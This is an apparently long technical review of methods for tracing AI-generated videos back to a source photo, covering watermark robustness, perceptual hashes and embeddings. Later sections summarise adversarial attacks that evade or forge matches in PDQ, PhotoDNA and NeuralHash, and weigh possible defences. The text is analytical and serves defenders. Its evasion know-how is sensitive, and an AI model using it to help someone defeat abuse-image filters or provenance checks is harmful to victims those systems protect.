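A reading of 63 bits out of 100 can support the woman's one-to-one check. If half of the clips made from a marked photo reach 63, and 0.6% of unrelated clips do so by chance, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.006, or about 83, which turns even odds into a probability of nearly 99%. In a search through a million registered photos, the same reading can't identify the source, because about 6,000 other photos would match by chance. A match of 80 bits would be convincing in the search too.

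The length of the message matters as much as the accuracy. Reading 85% of the bits in a 100-bit message correctly is overwhelming evidence that the mark is present, whereas chance alone would match at least 27 bits of a 32-bit message (84%) about once in 18,000 tries. Accuracy percentages from methods with different message lengths are therefore not comparable as evidence.

The formula assumes that the stored message is unrelated to the reading network's output on unmarked pictures, but this assumption can fail. Lu and colleagues found that an older method, SSL, often scored above 70% on unmarked pictures. A reading network may output certain bits more often whatever the picture, so a message with many of the same bits will seem to be present even in pictures without it. An owner number padded with zeros could have this problem.

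If each photograph's hidden message is drawn at random, a message that played no part in making the clip will match each bit read from it half of the time, even if the reading is biased. The investigator can also generate millions of unused random messages as controls and put them through the whole procedure, including the search for the best frame and crop. The share that scores at least as high as the photograph's message is the false-match rate for that clip. Hashes and embeddings are harder to test this way because the investigator has to find suitable control photographs.

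The photo's owner needs to show that her message existed before the dispute, since anyone can extract the message from a clip and then write down one that matches. A dated entry in a register run by someone else would be enough. If she puts the same message on every photo she posts, it will identify her as the owner but not which photo was used.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how much clips differ. For their watermark benchmark, W-Bench, Lu and colleagues animated 1,000 marked images with Stable Video Diffusion. They skipped the first frames, which closely resemble the photo, and measured how many later frames they could recognise as marked with one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked images. TrustMark was best at 39.6%, followed by the sturdier version of VINE at 36.3% and an older method, StegaStamp, at 30.9%. The nine other existing methods were all below 15%.

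By the coin-toss formula, a 100-bit message would need only 66 correct bits to meet that false-alarm rate. If every TrustMark frame had kept close to the 74 correct bits that Jeong and colleagues measured on average, nearly all would have passed. The two tests used different pictures and frames, but the gap suggests that some clips keep most of the mark and others almost none. So even when the owner marked the photo, a failed reading is weak evidence that a video wasn't made from it.

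### Simulating video in training

In *I2VWM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 32-bit watermark withstand these distortions without running a video generator during training. They trained one network to mark pictures and another to read the mark, and damaged each marked picture before the second network read it. The damage included the usual crops, noise and JPEG compression, plus two kinds meant to resemble the effects of video generation.

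The software passes the picture through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. This removes fine detail much as a video model's autoencoder would. To make parts of the picture look as if they had drifted, the software picks random shifts at a coarse grid of points, smooths them into a field that covers the whole picture, and moves the pixels accordingly. At intervals, it checks which kinds of damage cause the most errors in reading the mark and applies those more often.

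The software aligns a video's frames before reading the message. An optical-flow network estimates how pixels moved between the opening frame and each other frame, and the software moves them back to their positions in the opening frame. It then reads a message from each aligned frame and takes the most common value for each bit. This works best if errors in different frames are independent, which they are not entirely, because all the frames show the same scene. In a comparison on the same generated videos, the message was read considerably more accurately with alignment than without it.

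To measure how long a mark lasts, Wang and colleagues introduced the *robust diffusion distance*, roughly the number of frames before the average bit accuracy falls below 90%. They animated 50 marked photos with each of four open models, CogVideoX, Wan 2.1, Hunyuan and Stable Video Diffusion, and compared I2VWM with seven other watermarks. I2VWM did best on every model. Accuracy fell with almost every method as the clips went on, and with Stable Video Diffusion the distance was zero for all eight methods because accuracy was below 90% even in the first frame.

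Wang and colleagues suggest that Stable Video Diffusion's videos differ more from the photo because the model takes no text prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, since WaTeRFlow read 96.9% of the bits in the opening frames of videos from a version of the same model. The difference in results may come from the watermark or the photos, as the I2VWM test used photos of much higher resolution.

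The commercial generators gave better results. On ten videos each, the distance was 120 frames for Kling 2.1 and 47 for Hailuo 02. Kling 2.1's clips in Chen and colleagues' test had 121 frames, so if these were the same length, the mark lasted almost to the end. Wang and colleagues think that better video quality preserves the mark, and that commercial models may let the photo influence distant frames more strongly. Ten videos is a small sample, however. There is also a risk of accidental matches, because an unrelated message will match 90% of the 32 bits, or about 29, once in 780,000 tries. That is rare enough for checking the woman's one photo, but searching a register of a million would produce about one accidental match.

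The method also needs all the frames in their original order. If an uploader has removed the opening, the software aligns the remaining frames to a picture in which the woman may already have moved, putting the mark out of place from the start. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't handle trimmed or reordered videos, or random rotations.

### Training on a generator's own frames

WaTeRFlow goes further by including a video generator in the training. Running a full generator thousands of times would be too slow, so Jeong and colleagues used AnimateLCM, which needs only two to four denoising steps. It makes four frames from each marked picture, and the optical-flow software moves their pixels back to match the first frame. The reading network learns to recover the message from these aligned frames, from the marked picture itself, and from a version of the picture that an AI image editor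 has changed.

Two additions to the training objective account for much of the improvement. The first, the *temporal consistency loss*, penalises the reading network when its output changes from one aligned frame to the next:

L = 1/(M − 1) · Σ |D(a_l) − D(a_{l−1})|²,

where M is the number of frames, a_l is the l-th aligned frame and D(a_l) is the list of 100 numbers that the network gives for it, one per bit. The message is the same in every frame, so any change must be an error. Without this term, the average accuracy on video frames fell from 85.0% to 79.1%.

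The second addition keeps the CLIP embedding of the marked photo close to that of the original. Stable Video Diffusion uses both this embedding and the latent code to guide the video. If the mark changes the embedding, the opening frame differs from the photo and loses part of the mark. Without this addition, accuracy on the opening frame fell from 96.9% to 89.6%.

With both terms, the average over the whole clip was 84.96%, compared with 73.92% for VINE, the best of the older methods in the test. According to the coin-toss table, a match at WaTeRFlow's average would occur by accident once in 4 trillion comparisons, and a match at VINE's about once in a million, though a typical clip may fall below the average. Jeong and colleagues also tested 100 of the photos on CogVideoX, which has a different architecture from the generator used in training, and on Vidu Q2, a commercial service. WaTeRFlow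 was more accurate than the other four methods on both.

These tests use clips in which the generator keeps the opening frame close to the photo. When Jeong and colleagues increased the movement in Stable Video Diffusion, accuracy fell, and in one clip with more movement a fire hydrant had vanished by the last frame. They expect lower accuracy if a generator changes the opening frame substantially or works very differently from the models used in training. They leave deliberate removal of the mark as an open problem.

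None of these tests covers reference conditioning. The model that makes the ferry clip is unlikely to copy faint pixel changes from the café wall or from a jacket the woman is no longer wearing. Until somebody tests this, an investigator shouldn't expect a watermark to survive.

### Moving the frames back to the photo

Flow of Truth, whose test videos supplied the figures for how quickly frames drift from a photo, doesn't store a message. Chen and colleagues embed the same faint pattern, the *template*, in every protected photo and use it to estimate where each part of the photo went. The method has the following steps:

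1. A network adds the template to the photo before the owner posts it.
2. After someone has animated the photo, a second network extracts what is left of the template from a frame of the video.
3. A third network compares the extracted template with the original one and estimates a displacement for every pixel, together with a measure of confidence.
4. The software uses the displacements to move the frame's pixels back to their places in the photo.
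5. It combines the results from all available frames into one picture, giving more weight to pixels it is more confident about.

In step 4, the pixel at position (x, y) in the recovered picture comes from position (x + Fₓ, y + F_y) in the frame, where Fₓ and F_y are the estimated displacements. Step 5 takes the weighted average

recovered picture = Σ Cₜ · Rₜ / Σ Cₜ,

where Rₜ is the picture recovered from frame t and Cₜ is the confidence in each of its pixels.

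An investigator can therefore estimate the photo from the clip alone, even if the opening frame is missing. I2VWM also moves pixels back, but only as far as the opening frame. Flow of Truth estimates the displacement for each frame separately, so errors don't build up from one frame to the next.

Chen and colleagues trained the networks on photos that they had put through an autoencoder and then distorted with movements from optical-flow datasets, which include animated film scenes and synthetic moving objects. Finally, they adjusted two of the networks using 20 videos from Kling 2.1. Because Kling 2.1 is also one of the four generators in the test, its results may be slightly inflated.

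Chen and colleagues compared both the recovered pictures and the unprocessed videos with the source photos. The table shows the average pHash similarity for the 816 test videos, first with all frames and then with part of the opening removed.

| Frames removed from the start | Unprocessed video | Recovered picture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| First 30% | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.040 |
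| First 60% | 0.786 | 0.817 | 0.031 |
| First 90% | 0.810 | 0.835 | 0.025 |

If we again read the score as the share of equal bits, the picture recovered with all frames present would differ from the photo by about 36 bits in a 256-bit hash, instead of 60. That average would still be above a threshold of 31 bits, though many clips would probably pass.

Removing the first 30% of the frames eliminates more than half of the gain. With the first 90% removed, the recovered picture is only slightly closer to the photo than the raw frames are, and on the DINO embedding the two are nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.903. The method can still use a clip without its opening, but it then has little advantage over comparing the frames directly.

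Movement is the main reason. For each clip, Chen and colleagues compared the estimated displacements with those from a strong optical-flow program that was given both pictures. The average error was about 7 pixels for CogVideoX, whose clips have fairly little movement, 22 for Kling 2.1, 29 for Wan 2.2 and 31 for Dreamina S2.0.

The error also depends on the kind of movement. It averaged 22 pixels for camera movements, which shift the whole picture in an orderly way, even though these clips contained the largest movements. It averaged 26 pixels for scenes with several people and 32 for scenes in which one person interacts with things, such as a man taking food out of an oven. In the scenes with several people, about three-quarters of the fast-moving pixels were more than five pixels off. Arms, hands and objects move in different directions, cover one another and change shape, and the model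 may redraw them completely. The café clip, with its cup and turning head, is the kind of scene with the largest error.

Because every protected photo carries the same template, finding the template in a clip shows only that somebody used a protected photo. To identify which one, the investigator has to compare the recovered picture with the candidates, by hash, embedding or eye. This will probably distinguish a photo of a café from one of a birthday party, but small alignment errors may blur the recovered picture too much to distinguish two shots from the same burst.

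The woman's one-to-one check can alternatively be done without a template. She has the photo, so ordinary optical-flow software can align the frames to it directly. Chen and colleagues include a similar method for reference, aligning the later frames to the opening frame. With the first 90% of the frames excluded from the comparison, it reached a pHash similarity of 0.912, against 0.835 for Flow of Truth. But aligning a clip to a candidate photo makes it look more like that photo even if the candidate is wrong, so the investigator must align it to the control photographs in the same way. The template avoids this bias because the recovered picture doesn't depend on any candidate.

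Flow of Truth can also support a separate watermark that holds a message. Adding its template on top of RoSteALS, an existing watermark, and using the template to realign the frames raised the bit accuracy after video generation from 73% to 83%. Adding the template on top of another watermark, InvisMark, left the accuracy after video generation at 54% and reduced the accuracy on the untouched photo from 87% to 54%, apparently because the two signals interfered. An owner who wants to combine two marks should first check that both remain readable.

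### The photo has to carry the mark before anyone copies it

The biggest limitation of all three methods is that the owner must mark the photo before posting it. The woman posted her café picture two summers ago without a mark, and she can't add one to the copies other people have already saved. If she replaces the post with a marked version, future clips made from that version could be traced, but the disputed clip would be no easier to trace. The same is true of the hundreds of pictures in a feed like MG's.

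She also has no control over photos that others take of her. The friend who took the café shots and the colleague who photographs her at an office party would have to mark their pictures too, because a single unmarked photo is enough to make an unmarked clip. If cameras, phones or platforms marked every picture by default, these photos would be covered, but the register would hold billions of messages rather than a million. With a billion random 100-bit messages, a threshold of 80 matching bits would produce an accidental match about half the time, so the system would have to require closer to 85.

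Even for a marked photo, a strong detection result shows only that the mark is in the video, and someone might have copied it there from another picture. An uploader can also try to remove the mark before or after generating the video.

Other tools alter a photo in advance to prevent people from animating it well, but they don't help trace a video made from it. I2VGuard alters the photo so that the generator's internal calculations resemble those for a fixed, unrelated video, which degrades the result. I2V-DETACH weakens the model's attention to the photo when it generates frames, so the video drifts to other content. In Lee and colleagues' tests on CogVideoX, the DINO similarity between photo and frames was 89 for unprotected photos, 83 with I2VGuard and 66 with I2V-DETACH. Raters scored the clips' faithfulness to the photo at 4.1 out of 5 for I2VGuard and 1.5 for I2V-DETACH. Neither tool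 embeds a message that an investigator could read, and the better the protection works, the less of the photo remains in the clip to match with hashes or embeddings or to carry a watermark. An owner therefore has to choose between preventing a recognisable clip and being able to prove where it came from.

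## How well the methods withstand an uploader who tries to avoid a match

The man who made the café clip may change it, or the photo he starts from, to prevent a match with the woman's photos. He usually wants viewers to recognise her, so he can't blur her face or swap it for another. But he rarely needs to keep the table, the sign or the framing, the details that tie the clip to one photo.

How well a method holds up depends on how much effort he makes. Four levels cover most cases:

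- *Plain reposting.* He posts the clip as the generator delivered it, and the platform compresses it. This costs him nothing and spoils nothing.
- *Ordinary edits.* He mirrors or crops the clip, trims the start, adds a caption or re-encodes it. This takes a few minutes in any video app and costs him some picture quality, part of the frame or a second of footage.
- *Changed input.* He alters the photo with an AI editor before animating it, or gives it to the model only as a reference for her appearance. This takes an extra generation or two. The café may disappear, and her face may look a little less like her because another model has redrawn it.
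- *Targeted attack.* He calculates small changes that push a picture past the match threshold of a particular matcher. This takes skill and computing time for every picture, and it may leave visible noise.

### Plain reposting

Studies of evasion usually start with a copy that matches the original and measure how hard it is to alter the copy so that it no longer matches. An image-to-video clip may fail to match even if the uploader makes no attempt to evade detection, because generating the video already changes the photo a lot. If the scores for 816 generated videos are interpreted as described earlier, the average frame differed from its photo by about 60 of 256 bits, nearly twice Meta's threshold for PDQ.

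A hash will still match many ordinary reposts on the frame closest to the photo, especially if the video opens with the whole photo. Embeddings and watermarks do much worse with some generators than with others, so a missed match is not evidence that the uploader tried to hide something.

### Ordinary edits

PDQ is not the only hash weakened by cropping, borders and mirroring. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) applied common edits to 1.28 million photographs and measured how many bits of Apple's NeuralHash changed. Moderate compression changed about 2%, but mirroring changed 29%, and even a slight rotation had a noticeable effect. Madden and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,000 photos. Compression never changed as many as 10% of PDQ's bits, but darkening the edges of the picture did so for 88% of the photos, and random rotation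 did so for all of them. PhotoDNA was the most sensitive of the three hashes to resizing, which changed more than 10% of its hash for 99% of the photos.

In the baseline test in *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023), PDQ recognised 99% of pictures that had lost most of their area to cropping, but only about half of the compressed ones. This contradicts every other test of PDQ described so far, including the police test in Australia. The most likely explanation is that the rows for cropping and compression are swapped in the paper's table.

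Struppek and colleagues warn that many of these edits, such as mirroring or a change of colour, are reversible, so a person could hide a picture from a filter and restore it later. An investigator can also reverse them, but this requires more comparisons and so raises the false-match rate.

Trimming, however, removes frames that nobody can restore. It makes hashes less reliable, along with watermark readers that rely on the opening frame, but embeddings tolerated it fairly well in the small Chameleon test. Re-encoding usually removes the provenance record as well.

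### Changing the photo before generation

If the man has an AI editor move the woman to a park and then animates the result, the background, framing and light of her original photo are gone, so a hash has almost nothing left to match. Embeddings also do badly. SSCD scored only 14.8% in the earlier search for the originals of prompt-edited stills, which had not been animated.

A watermark could in principle survive, because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Jeong and colleagues tested this with the same five watermarks and 500 photos they had used for ordinary image-to-video generation. Before animating each marked photo, they either edited it according to a text instruction or put it through *regeneration*, in which a diffusion model adds some noise to the picture and then removes it, redrawing the fine detail. The last column of the table applies the coin-toss formula to the average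 accuracy after editing.

| Watermark | No change to the photo | Edited first | Regenerated first | Chance that an unrelated message matches as well after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-Wide (100 bits) | 63.4% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 3% |
| WAM (32 bits) | 63.9% | 61.6% | 60.7% | 11% |
| TrustMark (100 bits) | 73.8% | 69.1% | 53.5% | 1 in 11,000 |
| VINE (100 bits) | 73.9% | 66.6% | 71.8% | 1 in 2,300 |
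| WaTeRFlow (100 bits) | 85.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 1 in 1.8 billion |

TrustMark was among the better methods on unaltered photos, but regeneration brought its accuracy close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. VINE lost only two percentage points to regeneration but seven to editing. So a watermark's score on one kind of change doesn't reliably predict its score on another. Only WaTeRFlow kept enough of the message to identify a photo in a large register.

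WaTeRFlow was trained on pictures changed by an AI editor, though not the one used in this test. Without that part of the training, its accuracy after editing fell from 80.2% to 77.5%, so most of its advantage must come from something else. Milder changes to the photo did little harm. With added noise, blur, compression, or changes in brightness or contrast, WaTeRFlow's accuracy was between 81% and 86%. VINE's rose from 73.9% to between 75% and 80% after the same changes, for reasons the paper doesn't explain.

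None of these changes was meant to defeat a particular watermark, so the results don't show whether a mark would survive an uploader who studies it and tries to erase it. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier reports that editing with diffusion models easily removes marks from still pictures. Someone who edits a photo only to change the scene may also destroy its mark without knowing it was there.

A video made with reference conditioning contains even less evidence of the source photo, so the woman would probably need the generator company's logs to show which photo was used. If the man edited the photo before uploading it, the logs would contain the edited version.

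### Targeted attacks on hashes

Research on targeted attacks has focused on perceptual hashes, because platforms use them to find known abuse images. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker fully knows the matching algorithm. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the outputs. All the attacks described here are on still pictures.

Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan to check pictures on users' own devices. Software that runs on a device is hard to keep secret, and Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac. Their white-box attack on 10,000 photos changed every hash with alterations that people could hardly see. They also changed the hash of 98% of the photos by altering about 21 pixels on average. These results counted a single changed bit as a success, which would not be enough against a system that tolerates some differing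 bits. When the researchers required more than half of the bits to change, the attack still succeeded on every photo, and the altered pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, attacked reverse image search engines without knowing how they worked. They altered pictures to defeat a public hash and relied on the same changes working against the search engines. In controlled tests, an attack designed for pHash hid the true match for 88% of queries under pHash and for 74% to 84% under other hashes.

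They then searched for 50 photos of models' faces, before and after altering the photos, and checked 2,578 results by hand. The table shows how many of the 50 searches had a true match among the first ten results.

| Search engine | Original photo | Altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 50 | 0 |
| Google | 48 | 18 |
| Yandex | 43 | 29 |
| Bing | 17 | 0 |

Hao and colleagues report a 100% success rate on both TinEye and Bing, but the TinEye result is much stronger evidence because Bing had found only 17 of the photos to begin with. A smaller trial with five photos had worked less well, and they made the alterations stronger for the larger test while keeping the pictures acceptable to look at. The search engines have presumably changed since 2021, but this study still comes closest to the situation of an investigator who takes a frame from a clip and searches the web for the photo behind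 it.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021; published at USENIX Security 2022) tested five hashes, including pHash and PDQ, against a black-box attacker who could obtain the hash of any picture as often as needed. The attacker made 10,000 attempts on each hash, and only one attempt in total failed to avoid a match. The test excluded photos with faces for privacy reasons, so the result doesn't directly cover portraits.

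The paper also explains why small changes are enough. Take the version of pHash that keeps its 64 numbers instead of rounding them to bits. It shrinks the picture to a grid of 32 by 32 cells and applies the cosine transform, which never lengthens a difference. If x is the shrunken picture, δ the change to it and h the hash, then

|h(x + δ) − h(x)| ≤ |δ|,

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. To move the hash by more than a threshold T, the attacker has to change the picture by more than T, and a change only just above T can be enough. The largest threshold in the test was 1.6. Spread over 1,024 cells, that is 1.6/32 = 0.05, or 5% of the range from black to white in a typical cell. The black-box attack stayed within twice the theoretical minimum for 96% of pictures.

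Adding altered copies to the hash list as they turn up would not reliably catch other altered copies of the same picture. Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures and found that the hashes of these versions were about as far from each other as the match threshold.

Prokos and colleagues extended the work to PhotoDNA, using a copy of the program leaked in 2021. Their attacker didn't see any hashes and learned only whether each altered picture still matched. An attack took less than an hour. One altered photo of a boat was still clear even though its hash was more than twice the threshold distance from the original's. They show examples but give no success rate, and their experiments on PDQ tested collisions, not evasion.

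In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one method to attack pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. They report higher success rates in fewer rounds of computation than earlier attacks. They argue that earlier attackers wasted effort by adjusting individual pixels, because hashes such as PDQ respond to patterns across the whole picture.

### Why one study found the hashes robust

Madden and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They argue that earlier studies gave the attacker unrealistic freedom, and that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash show "significant robustness" under sensible limits. In their tests on 100 photos, the attacker could request at most 5,000 hashes per photo, could distort the photo by at most 10% of the brightness range on average, and had to change more than 30% of the hash bits. The table shows the success rate of their best attack under this rule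 and two easier ones.

| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |

The attack evaded PhotoDNA for 92 of the 100 photos even under the strictest rule, so the figures don't support the conclusion that PhotoDNA is robust. Madden and colleagues are more careful in an appendix, where they describe only PDQ and NeuralHash as robust.

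The results for PDQ depend heavily on the 30% rule, which was chosen because the hashes of most unrelated pictures differ by more than that. But to avoid a match, an altered picture's hash only has to differ by more than the match threshold, and Meta's threshold of 31 bits is 12% of a PDQ hash. At that threshold, the success rate would be somewhere between 10% and 64%, even with only 5,000 queries.

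The results of Jain and colleagues differ from those of Madden and colleagues because of the number of queries and the image quality, not the thresholds. Jain and colleagues used thresholds of 70, 85 and 90 bits for PDQ, or 27% to 35% of the hash. They allowed up to eight million queries per photo, though most photos needed far fewer, and set no fixed limit on distortion. At the threshold of 90 bits, 73% of their PDQ attacks stayed within the 10% distortion that Madden and colleagues allow. Their success rate of almost 100% therefore includes pictures with more visible changes, which Madden and colleagues would have counted as failures.

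A limit of 5,000 queries may be realistic if the hash program runs only on a company's server. But PDQ is public, so anyone can compute as many PDQ hashes as they like on their own computer. The limit also partly reflects the researchers' own equipment, since they note that slow versions of the programs restricted how many photos and queries they could process.

The studies are therefore compatible. An attacker with many queries can evade all of these hashes. Against an attacker with few queries, PDQ resists well at a loose threshold and moderately at the recommended one, NeuralHash resists at a loose threshold, and PhotoDNA hardly resists at all.

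### What changes when the copy is a video

Hiding a generated clip from a hash match is a different task from the one the attackers in these studies faced. Adding faint noise to the photo before generation might not help, because the generator's encoder discards fine detail, which is also how it damages watermarks. An uploader who edits the finished clip has to alter every frame that resembles the photo, because an investigator uses the smallest hash distance across all frames and one unaltered frame is enough for a match. The platform's compression could then weaken the edits.

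But an uploader also has less to hide, because the generated frames already differ from the photo. On average, frames in the 816 generated videos probably differed from their source photo in about 23% of their hash bits, whereas Madden and colleagues' attack changed 20% of PDQ's bits for only one photo in ten. The comparison is rough because the hashes and pictures differ, but it suggests that a clip with a lot of motion can differ more from its source than a still altered by a limited attacker. For most uploaders, trimming the start of the video will be far easier than a targeted attack and nearly as effective against a hash.

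Embeddings are harder to evade by accident, but they are probably no harder to evade on purpose. SSCD, DINO and CLIP are public networks, so an attacker could study them as closely as Struppek and colleagues studied NeuralHash, which is itself built on an embedding. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices by a group of security researchers, access to a model, or merely to its training data, makes it possible to alter almost any content so that it escapes detection. Copy-detection networks are unlikely to be an exception, but the success rates for NeuralHash can't be assumed to apply to them. If the investigator compared many frames and enlarged crops, an attack would also have to work on all of them at once.

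A second-stage matcher that compares two pictures patch by patch would probably be harder to evade, since the attacker would have to disrupt many local matches. Faint noise would not stop a person who compares the café photo with the clip from seeing the same passer-by in the same window.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against small changes is a looser threshold. The woman can use one because she is comparing one clip with one photo. None of the random pairs of edited Flickr photos came closer than 52 bits in PDQ, so with a threshold of 50, the chance that an unrelated photo matches somewhere in her 3,600 comparisons would probably be below 0.1%. A threshold of 50 would also match more of the frames that moved moderately. It would not help distinguish her photo from the next shot in the burst, which would also match more often.

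A platform can't loosen the threshold so freely. For WhatsApp, Jain and colleagues assumed 4.5 billion pictures a day and a hash list of 100,000. They estimated that a PDQ threshold of 70 would wrongly flag about one million pictures a day, and a threshold of 90 about 1.6 billion. Neither threshold stopped their attack.

Developers can also make the hash harder to attack by training it on edited and attacked pictures. Madden and colleagues expect this to make NeuralHash less sensitive to ordinary edits. Struppek and colleagues think it would force attackers to make larger changes but would never make a network entirely secure. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) instead adds a system called DualShield around an existing hash, without retraining it. DualShield protects the published reference picture and strengthens the matching decision. If protecting the reference picture means treating the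 photo before its owner publishes it, the defence, like a watermark, comes too late for the café photo.

Using several hashes together may help, because a change that defeats one may leave another intact, but an attacker can prepare for all of them. Hao and colleagues built a search system that used five hashes, and an attacker who prepared for all five hid the true match in every search, though the changes were slightly more visible. All five were fairly simple summaries of light and dark, so the test did not show how well a combination of more varied methods would hold up. Combining a hash with an embedding, a watermark and a comparison of details would probably be harder to defeat, but it would also produce more false matches if a match on any one of them were enough.

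Keeping the algorithm secret has not worked well. Microsoft restricts PhotoDNA with confidentiality agreements, yet a copy leaked. Hao and colleagues successfully attacked search engines without knowing their methods. Jain and colleagues considered giving each system its own secret selection of wave patterns, but concluded that this probably wouldn't stop a black-box attack. It would also make the hash worse at recognising ordinary copies, since pHash and PDQ already use the most informative patterns. Changing the algorithm regularly would make attackers repeat their work, but the operator would need the original pictures to compute new hashes, and many hash lists exist so that nobody has to store those pictures.

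Keeping the hashing algorithm secret can also conflict with the interests of the people the system protects. Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, lets people report sexual pictures taken of them before they turned 18. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, found that the service computes the PDQ hash in the visitor's browser. The picture therefore never leaves the person's device, but anyone can obtain the algorithm. If the algorithm were kept secret on a server, victims would have to upload their pictures.

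Jain and colleagues also discuss longer hashes, which could distinguish more pictures and allow a looser threshold. But longer hashes also reveal more about the picture, as two studies that tried to reconstruct faces from hashes agree. Hawkes and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 celebrity photos, and its output showed features such as hair colour and face shape. Madden and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the reconstructed faces were not good enough to identify anyone.

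Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of the hash bits at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change helped. Flipping 10% of the bits cut the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27% under the 30% rule, but the rate stayed at 100% under the 10% rule. They didn't measure the effect on honest matching, which could be severe. Flipping 10% of PDQ's 256 bits puts even an exact copy about 26 bits from the original. A copy that started 10 bits away would end up about 34 bits away on average, too far to match under Meta's threshold.

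Limiting the number of queries has better support. The number of queries accounts for much of the difference between the studies on PDQ, and a platform can limit it by restricting how often an account may test similar pictures. But a limit works only if the attacker can't run the same algorithm elsewhere, and it may inconvenience people who upload many similar pictures for ordinary reasons. PhotoDNA failed within 5,000 queries, so the limit for that hash would have to be much lower.

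Human review doesn't prevent evasion in an automatic system, because reviewers see only what the system has flagged. As a partial remedy for searches, Hao and colleagues suggest letting a user who is investigating a suspicious picture switch on a more permissive mode and sort through the extra false matches. They also tried searching with several randomly altered versions of a picture, so that nobody could prepare for the exact versions used. In a preliminary test on Google, this recovered some of the hidden matches.

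In the woman's one-to-one check, a person can compare the clip and photo from the start, so a targeted attack that leaves the picture looking the same does very little to avoid a match. Human review takes too long to do for every upload but is reasonable for one disputed clip. It is least useful when the input photo was changed, because the details a person would compare are no longer there.

The table shows the results for each method and level of effort. A dash marks a combination that none of the studies described here tested.

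| Method | Plain reposting | Ordinary edits | Changed input | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hash | Average frame similarity about 0.77 (pHash) | Cropping and mirroring defeat PDQ unless the investigator undoes them; trimming removes the best frames | – | On stills, almost all succeed with many queries; with 5,000 queries, 64% on PDQ under the 10% rule and 1% under the 30% rule |
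| Embedding | SSCD scores from 48 to 98, depending on the generator | Source ranked first in 73% of cases after trimming, in a small test | SSCD scores 14.8% on prompt-edited stills; reference conditioning: – | NeuralHash: 100% on stills (white-box); CLIP, DINO and SSCD: – |
| Provenance record | Survives only if the platform keeps it | Re-encoding usually removes it | Lists the edited picture, if it lists any | Needs no targeted attack, since ordinary re-encoding removes it |
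| Watermark in the photo | 63% to 85% of bits correct | Compression costs less than one point; trimming disrupts alignment | 60% to 80% after editing, 53% to 82% after regeneration; reference conditioning: – | – |

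## False matches made on purpose

The man who made the café clip wants to hide a true match. Other people gain from a false match, in which a video matches a photo that wasn't used to make it. Someone who wants an innocent video removed can try to make it match a picture that platforms block. Someone who wants money can produce his own photo and say that somebody animated it. An opponent of a matching system may only want to discredit it, or to set off more false alarms than its reviewers can handle. Struppek and colleagues add that a government could spread protest pictures altered to match a list of banned images, and then identify the people whose devices hold them.

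### Any two pictures, or one given hash

The opponent can choose both pictures, so any two that look different but share a hash will work. The claimant has a harder task, because the video already exists and he needs a photo that matches one of its frames. Cryptographers call this finding a *second preimage*.

For an ideal hash of k bits, matching one given hash takes about 2^k tries. Finding any matching pair takes only about 2^(k/2), because n pictures form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If NeuralHash's 96-bit hash were ideal, the claimant, who must match a given hash, would need about 8 × 10^28 tries, and the opponent, who needs only some matching pair, would need about 280 trillion.

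A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 comes close to this ideal because any change to the input scrambles the whole output, so a failed attempt gives the attacker no hint about what to try next. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes, so the attacker can make a small change, check whether the hash has moved closer to the target, and build on the changes that helped. The Educated Guesswork blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* doubts that anyone can design a perceptual hash without this weakness. A longer hash doesn't remove it, because the attacker is making gradual progress instead of guessing.

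An opponent may not need to alter a photo of a face to get a false match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran 202,599 celebrity photos through NeuralHash and found 12 collisions between visibly different pictures. The first came after about 70,000 photos. The same number of photos without people produced none. They estimate that for faces NeuralHash is only as good as an ideal 30.7-bit hash. At that rate, a claimant would have to search about 1.7 billion unaltered photos to match one given face, so altering a picture is more practical. Apple reproduced all of their NeuralHash results.

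A video gives the claimant more chances to fake a match than a still does. The investigator keeps the smallest distance between the photo and any frame, so the claimant has to make his photo match only one frame out of 120, and he can start with the closest. Someone who controls a copy of the video could also alter a single frame to match the photo, or splice in the photo itself for a twenty-fourth of a second.

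The investigator should therefore look at the distances in frame order. If a clip continues from a photo, the distances are normally small in the frames near that photo and grow gradually as things move. A single matching frame whose neighbours are 100 bits from the photo suggests that somebody planted that frame.

### The NeuralHash episode

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to compare photos bound for iCloud with a list of known child abuse images. Later that month, a programmer using the name AsuharietYgvar published what appeared to be the algorithm, taken from Apple's software. According to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*, within hours somebody had produced two clearly different pictures with the same hash.

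Apple replied that this was a generic version and not the one it would use for iCloud. It also pointed to safeguards described in its security review of the system (Apple, 2021). The company would learn of matches only when an account had about 30. A second, secret hash on its servers would then check the matching pictures to reject any that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. Finally, human reviewers would look at low-resolution copies.

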